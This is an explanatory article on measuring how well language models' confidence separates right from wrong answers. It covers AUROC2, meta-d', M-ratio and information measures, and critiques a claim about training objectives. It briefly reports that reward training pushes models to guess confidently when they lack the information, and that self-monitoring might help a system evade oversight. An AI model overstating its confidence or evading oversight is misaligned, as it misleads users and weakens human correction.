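# How training objectives shape the quality of language models' confidence

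## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be good, and what is claimed about training?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Such models write just as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, so people who rely on them want an estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct. This estimate is the model's confidence. Psychologists have long studied confidence in people under the name metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, and they distinguish two kinds of performance. Type-1 performance is how well someone does a task, such as answering questions. Type-2 performance is how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A model can be strong at one and weak at the other. It is not settled what determines a model's type-2 performance, but candidates include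 its size, architecture, data and training objective.

### Four readouts of one answer

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". A readout is a way of getting a confidence value for that answer. Four readouts are in common use, illustrated below with invented numbers.

Token probabilities come straight out of the network. Before it writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; say it gave 0.70 to "Can" and then 0.99 to "berra". The independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, averages the logarithms of these probabilities to get the mean token log-probability:

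(1/L) × Σ log p(token i, given the question and the tokens before it),

where L is the number of tokens in the answer. For "Canberra" this comes to (ln 0.70 + ln 0.99)/2, or about −0.18, and values nearer zero mean more confidence. Dividing by L keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. Cacioli describes the result as a measure of fluency, so it also reflects how predictable the wording was.

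Verbal confidence is a number, such as "95%", that the model writes when a user asks for one. It takes almost no extra compute, and it is the only measure of confidence most users see. But the model generates it like any other text, so there is no guarantee that it will be consistent. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes a known problem in which a model gives one answer at 100% confidence and then, on a second run of the same question, a different answer at 95%.

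A probe is a small classifier that a researcher fits to the network's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing the question and answer. Fitting it requires access to those activations and a set of questions with known answers. A probe can be useful because activations sometimes carry signals of truthfulness that the written text does not express, as earlier work cited in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found.

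Measuring agreement among samples requires only the model's output. The user asks the same question ten times with some randomness switched on; if seven runs answer Canberra and three answer Sydney, the agreement is 0.7. This takes ten runs instead of one. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, studied this measure together with verbal confidence because both need only the model's output.

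The choice of readout matters. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025), a review covering psychology and machine learning, reports that token probabilities usually track correctness better than the percentages models state. Steyvers and Peters suspect that some contradictory findings in the field arise because researchers use different readouts but call them all "confidence".

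### Calibration and sensitivity

A model's confidence can be good in two different senses. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, whatever the overall level of confidence.

Cacioli separates the two with a pair of hypothetical models. Model A reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Model B is right only 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. It is poorly calibrated, because its average confidence is 88%, 8 points above its accuracy. Expected calibration error, the usual summary in computer science, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence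 and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. This error is zero for model A. For model B, on 100 questions, the gap is 5 points on the 80 right answers and 60 points on the 20 wrong ones, which averages to 16 points.

Yet a user who wants to know which answers to trust gets nothing from model A, whose ten errors look exactly like its 90 successes. With model B the user can discard everything below 90% and lose only errors. Model B's fault is also much easier to repair, since anyone who has seen its record can read "95%" as certain and "60%" as wrong. No relabelling can help model A, because there is only one label to change. (Real models never separate their answers as cleanly as model B does.)

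### AUROC2

The most common measure of sensitivity is AUROC2, the area under the Type-2 receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, as the cut-off moves along the confidence scale. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance level is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

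Suppose a model gives four right answers, with confidence 95, 90, 80 and 60, and two wrong ones, with confidence 80 and 50. To compute AUROC2, we compare each right answer with each wrong one, which makes eight pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, 0.5 if the two are tied, and 0 otherwise. The four pairs with the wrong answer at 80 add up to 2.5 (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0), and the four with the wrong answer at 50 add up to 4. The total is 6.5 out of 8, so AUROC2 is about 0.81. Subtracting 20 from all six confidence values, or squaring them, would not change the result, because only their order matters. Model A above scores 0.5 because all its pairs are ties, and model B scores 1.

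Ties matter for verbal confidence because each tie between a right and a wrong answer pulls the measure towards 0.5. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values on one text classification task, and that more than half of its stated values were exactly 95%.

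In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) compared several readouts of confidence from Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about four billion parameters, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model's stated percentages reached an AUROC2 of 0.554, barely better than chance, and it declared near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions. The entropy of its first answer token, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over candidate tokens, reached 0.701, and a probe on the last layer reached 0.805. Ten samples reached 0.999, but that figure isn't comparable with the others because Cacioli counted how many samples were *correct*, which requires the answer key, rather than how many agreed with each other. The first three figures are comparable, and they strongly suggest that the model had information about its own errors but that its stated percentages left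 most of it out.

A serious weakness of AUROC2, as Steyvers and Peters point out, is that it also changes with Type-1 accuracy. Cacioli (2026) gives an example in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, a comparison of 33 models on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, AUROC2 for stated confidence rose from 0.565 to 0.771, but the newer model had mostly stopped making the older one's confident errors rather than gained self-knowledge. It correctly answered 82.6% of the 321 questions that the older model had got wrong at 70% confidence or more, and on those it still got wrong, its confidence fell by less than three points. Psychologists devised another measure, meta-d', to take Type-1 performance into account, though Cacioli wrote in July 2026 that it is not well defined for open-ended questions.

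### Why separation is worth having

The simplest use of confidence is abstention, where a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Cacioli tested this on four open models by keeping only the half of each model's trivia answers with the highest mean token log-probability. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for the base version of Llama 3 8B, and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma 2 9B, which had the lowest AUROC2 of the four. Gemma was still more accurate after abstaining because it started with higher accuracy, but its lower sensitivity limited its gain to 17 points, compared with 26 for Llama.

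Deferring to people works on the same principle. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), discusses the example of a hospital that sends a case to a clinician when the model's confidence is low. If the model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, the cases the clinician receives are no more likely than the others to be ones the model got wrong. Someone who supervises an AI agent and can inspect only a few of its many steps has the same problem. Liu and colleagues also caution that better self-monitoring could help a system evade oversight.

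### What each stage of training scores

Developers usually train a language model in stages, and each stage scores something different.

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. The network reads a passage and assigns probabilities to the next token. Its cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 on that token gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each token actually follows. If a certain context continues with "Canberra" seven times in ten and with "Sydney" the other three, a probability of 0.7 on "Canberra" gives an average loss of 0.61, while an overconfident 0.95 gives 0.93. But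 the rule rewards accurate predictions of the next piece of text, so a mistake that many people write down also gets a high probability.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples, often questions paired with the answers a developer wants. The loss is normally still cross-entropy, but computed only on the response tokens. It measures how closely the model reproduces the example response, regardless of whether that response is true or whether this particular model could have known it.

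In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response instead of learning from an example. A scoring procedure gives the response a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more probable. The reward may come from an automatic check of the answer or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Both can discourage the model from expressing doubt. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" always gets 0. The model therefore does better by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) mentions this incentive as part of the reason that models produce answers when they lack the information. Steyvers and Peters note in the preprint of their review that people tend to mark down responses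 that contain uncertainty, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reward models tend to favour confident ones.

A training objective combines a loss, the formula that scores an output, with targets, the outputs the model is supposed to produce. For example, two fine-tuning sets might both end every answer with a confidence percentage. In one set the percentage is always 95, while in the other it is high for questions the model usually gets right and low for the rest. Cross-entropy scores both sets with the same formula, but the model can match the percentages in the first set by always writing "95%", whatever the question.

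Most fine-tuning studies of confidence keep cross-entropy and change only the targets, and this change alone can have a large effect. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled a model's answers repeatedly and measured how much they agreed. They converted each level of agreement into the percentage of answers that were correct at that level, then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to state that percentage. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the area under the curve rose by 0.17 on new questions from the training domains. Accuracy did not change, so the gain was not a by-product of better answers, unlike the gain in the two Gemma models.

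### The claim

In April 2026 Cacioli wrote that "training objectives are the primary determinant of metacognitive readout quality". The claim appears in the introduction to the experiment on Gemma 3 4B, presented as "established" by three of Cacioli's own earlier papers.

In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, Cacioli (2026) replaced cross-entropy with squared error in small image classifiers and found that the gap in AUROC2 between two of their readouts shrank by about half. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to be more confident in correct answers, which changed its token probabilities but did not raise meta-d'. For the remaining support, Cacioli cites an atlas of seven leading models as evidence that the quality of a model's self-monitoring need not track its accuracy or size.

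The three different kinds of evidence do not clearly support the sentence, even together. Only the image classifier work changed the loss, and image classifiers are not language models. The fine-tuning study changed the targets and found no improvement in sensitivity, so it seems odd to cite it as evidence for the power of training objectives, unless the point is that those particular targets were wrong. The measures of confidence also differ. One study uses class probabilities and another uses mean token log-probability, while the paper that makes the claim is about stated percentages.

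Calling the training objective a "determinant" of confidence quality is a causal claim, so testing it requires an experiment that changes the objective and holds everything else fixed. In the image study, Cacioli trained the same network of 2.1 million parameters under three objectives, with ten random seeds each, and matched the starting weights and the order of the data across objectives. In fine-tuning, a shuffled-target control serves a similar purpose. Researchers train a second model in the same way, but randomly reassign the confidence targets among the questions. If the second model improves as much as the first, the content of the targets did not cause the improvement. The outcome measure also has to be unaffected by changes in accuracy, as the Gemma models show.

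Calling the objective "primary" requires more evidence, since it ranks the objective above everything else. To support that ranking, someone would have to train models of several sizes under several objectives on the same data, then compare how much each factor changes the same measure on the same readout. Neither the image study nor the fine-tuning study varied size. Comparing finished models from different companies isn't enough, because they differ in data, architecture, size and every stage of training at once. If size fails to predict sensitivity among them, any of the other differences could be responsible. In the second version of the 33-model atlas, Cacioli states that the study tests no causal mechanism and withdraws an earlier inference, drawn from two OpenAI models, that training recipe dominates scale. Liu and colleagues find that larger models generally do better, based on what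 they call a limited collection of data points, and judge the effect of post-training (everything after pretraining) to be "not yet well-established".

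## How does meta-d' work, and can it be applied to a language model's answers?

AUROC2 varies with accuracy, as the two Gemma models showed. Psychologists had already found the same problem in people, and Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau devised meta-d' to address it. Meta-d' expresses the quality of a person's confidence in the same units as their skill at the task, so a researcher can divide one by the other. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) reviewed measures of this kind as an alternative to simple correlations between confidence and accuracy, which response biases can distort.

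Maniscalco and Lau designed meta-d' for tasks with exactly two possible answers, but most questions people ask language models have more than two.

### From choices to d'

Suppose a model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, treats each judgement as based on a single value on a scale of evidence. The values vary from sentence to sentence, but they are higher on average for positive sentences than for negative ones. The two distributions overlap, so the model will mislabel some sentences. The standard version of the theory assumes that both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. The distance between their means, measured in standard deviations, is d'.

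The model answers "positive" when the reading lies above a cut-off, known as the criterion. Nobody can see the readings, but d' follows from two rates that anyone can count:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If the model labels 77% of positive sentences and 23% of negative ones as positive, d' is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. Its criterion is neutral, meaning it lies halfway between the centres of the two curves. If we call that point zero, the centres are at −0.75 and +0.75.

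### From confidence to meta-d'

In this theory, an ideal observer uses all of the evidence both to choose an answer and to set its confidence. Suppose it reports high confidence whenever the reading is more than 1 away from zero.

For positive sentences, the observer is right when the reading is above 0, which happens 77.3% of the time. It is right and highly confident when the reading is above 1, which happens 40.1% of the time. So it is highly confident on 40.1/77.3, or 52%, of its right answers. It is wrong 22.7% of the time, and wrong with high confidence (a reading below −1) 4.0% of the time, so it is highly confident on 4.0/22.7, or 18%, of its wrong answers. Negative sentences give the same figures by symmetry.

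A real model might also have a d' of 1.5 but be highly confident on 43% of its right answers and 23% of its wrong ones. Its confidence separates the two less well than it could. Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce those two percentages. Here, meta-d' is 0.9. With the centres at −0.45 and +0.45, the observer is right on 67.4% of all answers and both right and highly confident on 29.1%, so it is highly confident on 43% of its right answers (29.1/67.4). It is wrong on 32.6% and both wrong and highly confident on 7.4%, so it is highly confident on 23% of its wrong answers (7.4/32.6).

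M-ratio is then 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. The model's confidence is as informative as that of an ideal observer with 60% of the model's d'. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information used to make the choice. The ratio can exceed 1, for example if a person notices a slip just after answering.

Subtracting z scores directly, without the imaginary observer, gives the wrong value. For the ideal observer above, 52% of right answers and 18% of wrong answers got high confidence, so the subtraction gives z(0.52) − z(0.18), or about 0.97, when the correct value is 1.5. This method assumes bell curves, but the criterion cuts both curves at zero, so the readings behind right answers and the readings behind wrong answers each follow a curve with a piece missing. Meta-d' can account for the missing pieces only because it models the two-way choice that removed them.

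### Fitting it to real data

Two percentages and one confidence threshold can be matched exactly, but a five-point confidence scale gives 20 counts (two kinds of stimulus, two answers and five levels), and no single meta-d' will reproduce them all. Researchers therefore fit meta-d' by maximum likelihood. The computer starts with trial values for meta-d' and the confidence thresholds, and calculates the probability of each confidence level for each combination of stimulus and answer. It multiplies the logarithm of each probability by the corresponding count, adds up the results, and adjusts meta-d' and the thresholds until the total stops rising.

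Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe two constraints on the search. The thresholds must stay in order, and the ratio of criterion to d' must be the same for the imaginary observer as for the real one. The second constraint keeps a general preference for one answer from being mistaken for good or bad metacognition.

The calculation fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is infinite there. The usual fix, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. With no false alarms in 54 trials, the corrected rate is 0.5/55, or 0.9%, which gives a z of −2.36. The estimate is then finite, but its size depends heavily on the number of trials.

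M-ratio is meta-d' divided by d', so it becomes unstable when d' is small. A model with a meta-d' of 0.15 and a d' of 0.2 has an M-ratio of 0.75. An error of 0.1 in the estimate of d' would change the ratio to 1.5 if the estimate is too low, or 0.5 if it is too high.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures, including AUROC2, meta-d' and M-ratio, on six large datasets of people making two-way choices. In one test, Rahnev corrupted a few randomly chosen trials by lowering confidence by one point where the answer was right and raising it by one point where it was wrong. All 17 measures fell, as they should. In one dataset, corrupting 2% of the trials cut the average meta-d' from 1.14 to 0.98. But when Rahnev computed the measures on 50 trials at a time, the same corruption shifted them by only 0.35 of their ordinary random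 variation. The shift became as large as that variation only with 400 trials.

Many of the measures depended strongly on task performance, and most had poor test-retest reliability, meaning that one person's scores agreed poorly across occasions. Rahnev concludes that no measure is perfect, though M-ratio remains a good default according to Servajean and Servajean's summary of the work. Rahnev used only two-choice datasets because most of the measures don't apply to other data. *metasignal* (Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues, 2026) has since made all 17 measures available in a free Python package, which makes them easy to compute, even on data they don't suit.

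### Language models with a real two-way choice

Servajean and Servajean gave three models three tasks that suit meta-d'. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Each estimate used 10,000 trials, except in the first task. That task used 20,000 because d' was above 3 and simulations had shown that more data would help.

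| Task | Model | d' | meta-d' | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
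| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Every M-ratio is below 1, so the confidence ratings of all three models left out some of their evidence. GPT-5's M-ratio barely changed between tasks, while its AUROC2 ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. Over the nine rows, AUROC2 and d' had a rank correlation of 0.9, and meta-d' should remove this dependence on d'. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC2 than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

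These numbers are informative because d' is calculated from the labels "positive" and "negative" and meta-d' from the confidence ratings, so the two can differ. The method still has weaknesses. Servajean and Servajean mention recent work disputing that M-ratio is fully independent of d' and of the general level of confidence, and their tasks don't guarantee that the two curves are equally wide.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026), a much smaller study, reached a much lower figure. Nazzal wrote 45 short case descriptions and asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, whether each patient more likely had Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. Each prompt had three wordings, and excluding the cases that Nazzal had made deliberately undecidable left 108 trials. The model got 93.5% of them right, with a d' of 3.46,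 a meta-d' of 1.07 and an M-ratio of 0.31. That ratio would mean that the model's confidence reports reflected less than a third of the available evidence.

That conclusion rests on seven errors. All seven were Alzheimer's cases that the model took for depression, and they came from at most five of the case descriptions. The model never made the opposite mistake, so the 0.9% false-alarm rate used to calculate d' comes entirely from the log-linear correction. A single opposite mistake would have lowered d' from 3.46 to about 3.0. GPT-5's results on film reviews are another reason for doubt. Its d' of 3.24 and AUROC2 of 0.874 were very close to the small model's 3.46 and 0.876, yet its M-ratio was 0.86. Nazzal labels the 0.31 exploratory, which seems appropriate.

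### Why M-ratio stays near 1 on open-ended questions

Cacioli's study of four open models, the one with the abstention test, used open-ended questions. Each model answered 8,000 questions at each of seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, for a total of 224,000 answers. The March 2026 version reported M-ratios of 0.85 for Mistral 7B, 0.98 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, and 1.05 for both the base Llama and Gemma 2 9B. Taken at face value, these results would mean that three of these small models used their evidence almost perfectly, and better than GPT-5 did on film reviews, but later versions of the study dropped the measure.

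The first problem is calculating d', which requires two stimuli and two responses. A question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has thousands of possible answers, so it has neither pair and no hit rate. The analysis instead used "the answer is right" and "the answer is wrong" as the two stimuli, and a mean token log-probability above or below a cut as the two responses. The published d' values match a cut at the median. For Mistral on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 83% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones lie above the median, which gives a d' of 0.94 + 0.66 = 1.60.

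Mistral's d' measures how well log-probability separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones, not how well the model answers trivia questions. This d' is therefore already a Type-2 quantity. Mistral had the highest d' of the four models, although the scorer marked only 43% of its answers correct. Gemma had the lowest, 0.95, with 60% correct.

Meta-d' was then calculated from the same log-probabilities, sorted into finer levels on either side of the cutoff. So d' and meta-d' describe the gap between the same two curves and differ only in where they measure it.

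Suppose the log-probabilities of wrong answers follow a normal curve, and rescale them so that this curve has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let the right answers follow a normal curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ. At any cut k,

z(share of right answers above k) = (μ − k)/σ,

z(share of wrong answers above k) = −k.

The measured distance is the difference between these two lines:

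distance at k = μ/σ + k(1 − 1/σ).

If the curves are equally wide, σ is 1, so the second term is zero and the distance is μ at every cut. Meta-d' then equals d', and M-ratio is 1 whether μ is 0.2 or 3. A model with almost useless confidence therefore gets the same ratio as a model with excellent confidence.

Only a difference in shape can move the ratio away from 1. The z-ROC slope is the usual summary of that difference. If we plot the first z value against the second for every cut, the points fall on a line with slope 1/σ. A slope below 1 means that the right answers are more spread out than the wrong ones. With a slope of 0.8 and μ = 2, the distance is 1.6 at k = 0 and 2.0 at k = 2.

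The March version lists each model's accuracy in every quarter of its log-probability range, which is enough to measure the distance at three cuts. These are the results for TriviaQA at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Distance at top-quarter cut | Distance at median | Distance at bottom-quarter cut | z-ROC slope | Reported M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.67 | 1.60 | 1.31 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
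| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 1.57 | 1.39 | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.60 | 1.13 | 1.05 |

The middle column is d'. Meta-d' draws on the outer columns, though it weights them in a more complicated way than a plain average. The outer distances average 1.49 for both Mistral and the base Llama. Mistral's ratio falls below 1 because that average is less than its d' of 1.60. The base Llama has a d' of only 1.41, so its ratio rises above 1. Neither result reflects how much evidence reaches the confidence report.

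The reported M-ratios follow the slopes with a rank correlation of 0.95, the highest value possible when two of the four ratios are tied. But four models are very few, and other cuts, or curves of another shape, could combine a low slope with a ratio near 1. The algebra is a better reason to distrust the measure than the correlation is.

An earlier paper, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), came close to identifying this problem. It analysed three of the same models and noted that its curves came from confidence levels rather than from real changes of criterion, which makes them "pseudo type-1" curves in Maniscalco and Lau's terms. Using finer bins, it found slopes of 0.57 for Mistral, 0.63 for the instruction-tuned Llama and 0.78 for the base Llama. The models' later M-ratios follow the same order.

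Because of this mistake, the March version advised developers of systems that abstain to prefer models with a high M-ratio. As evidence, it reported that when each model kept only the more confident half of its answers, Gemma reached 77.4% accuracy and Mistral 70.7%, although Mistral had the higher AUROC2. But Gemma's lead came from its higher starting accuracy, as it did against the base Llama. Abstaining raised Mistral's accuracy by 28 points and Gemma's by only 17, so the model with the least useful confidence had tied for the highest M-ratio.

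### The same difficulty in a study of confidence scales

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested whether the scale a model uses to state its confidence matters. They gave six main models four-option exam questions, multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, and open-ended math problems with numerical answers. For all six, and for a seventh added as a check, M-ratio was higher on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual 0 to 100. It rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.68 for Qwen3-30B.

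None of these tasks is a two-way choice, so Dai and Wang had to define the Type-1 rates another way. Their hit rate is the share of right answers with confidence above a threshold, and their false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers above it. They define the Type-2 rates the same way, with the threshold at 0.9 or 0.95 of the scale. Both d' and meta-d' are therefore differences between z-transformed rates from the same confidence values, and M-ratio would be exactly 1 if the two thresholds were equal. A model doesn't pick one of four options or work out a sum by comparing its confidence with a threshold, though they call the Type-1 threshold the model's own decision criterion. The formula they print for meta-d' is also the shortcut that gives 0.97 for an ideal observer with a d' of 1.5.

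A fixed threshold can also distort comparisons between scales. "Above 0.9" means 91 or more on the 0–100 scale, 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale, and only 5 on a 0–5 scale. Models also tend to report a few round numbers. On the 0–100 scale, each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. The two Llama 4 models most often stated 90, which equals the 0.9 threshold but doesn't exceed it, while GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, which does. Part of the advantage of the 0–20 scale could come from where the models' most common values fall relative to the threshold.

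The scale probably has some effect, since calibration error also improved (from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2) while accuracy stayed about the same. But we can't tell from these M-ratios how much of a model's evidence is reflected in its stated confidence. AUROC2 on each scale would be a safer comparison, because it uses every threshold and accuracy hardly changed. Dai and Wang leave analyzing the full range of thresholds to future work.

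Servajean and Servajean write that researchers can apply meta-d' to open-ended questions by relabelling each answer as correct or incorrect, but that this may break the measure's assumptions. The algebra above suggests the problem is more serious, because when the confidence values also supply the "choice", the ratio stops measuring efficiency even if every assumption about the curves holds.

### Normalised metacognitive information

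Cacioli replaced M-ratio with a measure from Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*. It starts from the uncertainty about whether an answer is right. If a share p of the answers are right, that uncertainty, in bits, is the entropy

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 bit when half the answers are right and 0 when all of them are. Knowing the confidence usually reduces it. Meta-I is the size of the reduction:

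meta-I = h(overall accuracy) − Σ P(c) × h(accuracy at confidence c),

where the sum runs over the confidence levels c and P(c) is how often each level occurs. Normalised metacognitive information, or meta-I2r, is meta-I divided by h(overall accuracy). It is the share of the original uncertainty that confidence removes.

Dayan works through one person's results in a visual task. The person was right on 855 of 998 trials, which leaves 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether a given answer was right. They were right on 415 of the 420 trials with high confidence, which leaves 0.093 bits, and on 440 of the 578 trials with low confidence, which leaves 0.793 bits. The weighted average of these two values is about 0.499 bits. Subtracting it from 0.593 gives a meta-I of about 0.094 bits. Dividing meta-I by 0.593 gives a meta-I2r of 0.16, so knowing the person's confidence removes 16% of the uncertainty.

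The calculation needs only a confidence level and a mark of right or wrong for each answer. It doesn't require bell curves or a choice between two options, so it works for open-ended questions. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* applies measures of this kind to people's judgments in a face-matching task.

Cacioli describes meta-I2r as a measure of efficiency, but it doesn't separate poor use of the evidence from a lack of evidence, as M-ratio was meant to do. In the film-review example, where d' is 1.5, the ideal observer with two levels of confidence has a meta-I2r of about 8%, and the model with an M-ratio of 0.6 has about 3%. So 8% is a perfect performance there, but a reader couldn't tell that from the number alone. Dayan also offers a version called meta-I1r, which divides meta-I by what an ideal observer with the same d' would achieve. That version needs a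 d', so it again requires a two-way choice.

Finer confidence levels can raise meta-I2r. Dayan considers this a virtue, but it means that models can be compared only if their confidence levels are similarly fine. Meta-I2r also does not depend on whether confidence rises or falls with accuracy, so a model that was confident only when it was wrong would score as well as one that was confident only when it was right.

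### The scorer that missed correct answers

The new measure still relied on the same flawed data. A program had marked each of the 224,000 answers as correct if its text was at least 85% similar to an entry in a list of accepted answers. A long answer can fail that test even when it is right. For example, "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" is only about 30% similar to "Canberra".

Cacioli knew about part of this problem in the signal-detection paper, where a human check of 1,200 judgements showed that the program had missed 30.1% of the correct answers. The July 2026 version of the four-model study shows that the program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because some models write longer answers than others. This contradicts the signal-detection paper's assumption that the misses lowered scores uniformly across conditions and so left comparisons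 between them intact.

An uneven error like this can make models with equal metacognitive sensitivity appear to differ. Suppose two models each get 600 of 1,000 questions right and each have a true AUROC2 of 0.80. If the program misses 53% of the first model's correct answers, it records an accuracy of 28%, and 318 of the 718 answers it marks wrong are actually right. Comparisons between those 318 and the answers marked right average 0.5, so the measured AUROC2 falls to 0.557 × 0.80 + 0.443 × 0.5, or about 0.67. If the program misses 26% of the second model's correct answers, it records an accuracy of 44% and an AUROC2 of about 0.72. (This assumes that the misses are unrelated to confidence, but they depend on answer length, which may be related to it.) The measured accuracy and sensitivity are both wrong by amounts that depend on how wordy the model is, so any correlation between them across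 models is suspect.

Cacioli corrected the scorer, checked it against 1,830 human judgements and reran the analysis. The main change was that the results no longer supported the claim, made in the first two versions, that more accurate models monitor themselves less efficiently. On TriviaQA the rank correlation between accuracy and meta-I2r is still −0.80, but with four models a value that low would occur by chance one time in six. On Natural Questions, a second set of questions, the correlation is 0.00. In March each model's weakest subject had also seemed to depend on the model, but in July it was science and technology for all four.

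Other findings held up. The most informative model's confidence removed 1.98 times as large a share of the uncertainty as the least informative model's. The z-ROC slopes still differ, from 0.78 to 1.18, and the models come in the same order on both sets of questions. Raising the temperature lowered accuracy but left meta-I2r almost unchanged for three of the four models. Ranking the models by meta-I2r gives the same order as ranking them by the accuracy they gain from abstaining. This is a useful check, although the orders would match by chance one time in 24, and both quantities are calculated from the same confidence values and marks.

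The correction affects the debate about training, because Cacioli used the same meta-d' estimator in the April 2026 fine-tuning experiment. If meta-d' doesn't rise in such a study, the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers may not have moved further apart, but the result can't show what share of the model's evidence its confidence reflects.

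## What does cross-entropy training do to a confidence signal?

A language model learns its token probabilities in pretraining, which scores them with cross-entropy. Cacioli's claim about training objectives is based partly on an experiment that removed this loss from the training of small image classifiers and measured the effect on their confidence. The theory of cross-entropy predicts what such an experiment should find, and it explains some of the results better than Cacioli's account.

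### Why honest probabilities have the lowest loss

Suppose "Canberra" follows a certain context with frequency q, and "Sydney" follows it the rest of the time. If the network gives "Canberra" a probability of p and "Sydney" the remainder, its average loss is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q. The average loss is therefore lowest when p equals the true frequency q, as a proper scoring rule requires.

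Networks don't set p directly. They compute a raw score, called a logit, for each token, and the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Raising the logit for "Canberra" slightly raises p at a rate of p(1 − p), which cancels the denominator above and leaves a slope of p − q. On any single training example the next token either is "Canberra" or isn't, so a target y of 1 or 0 takes the place of q. The same formula holds for every token k in the vocabulary:

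gradient for logit k = p(k) − y(k).

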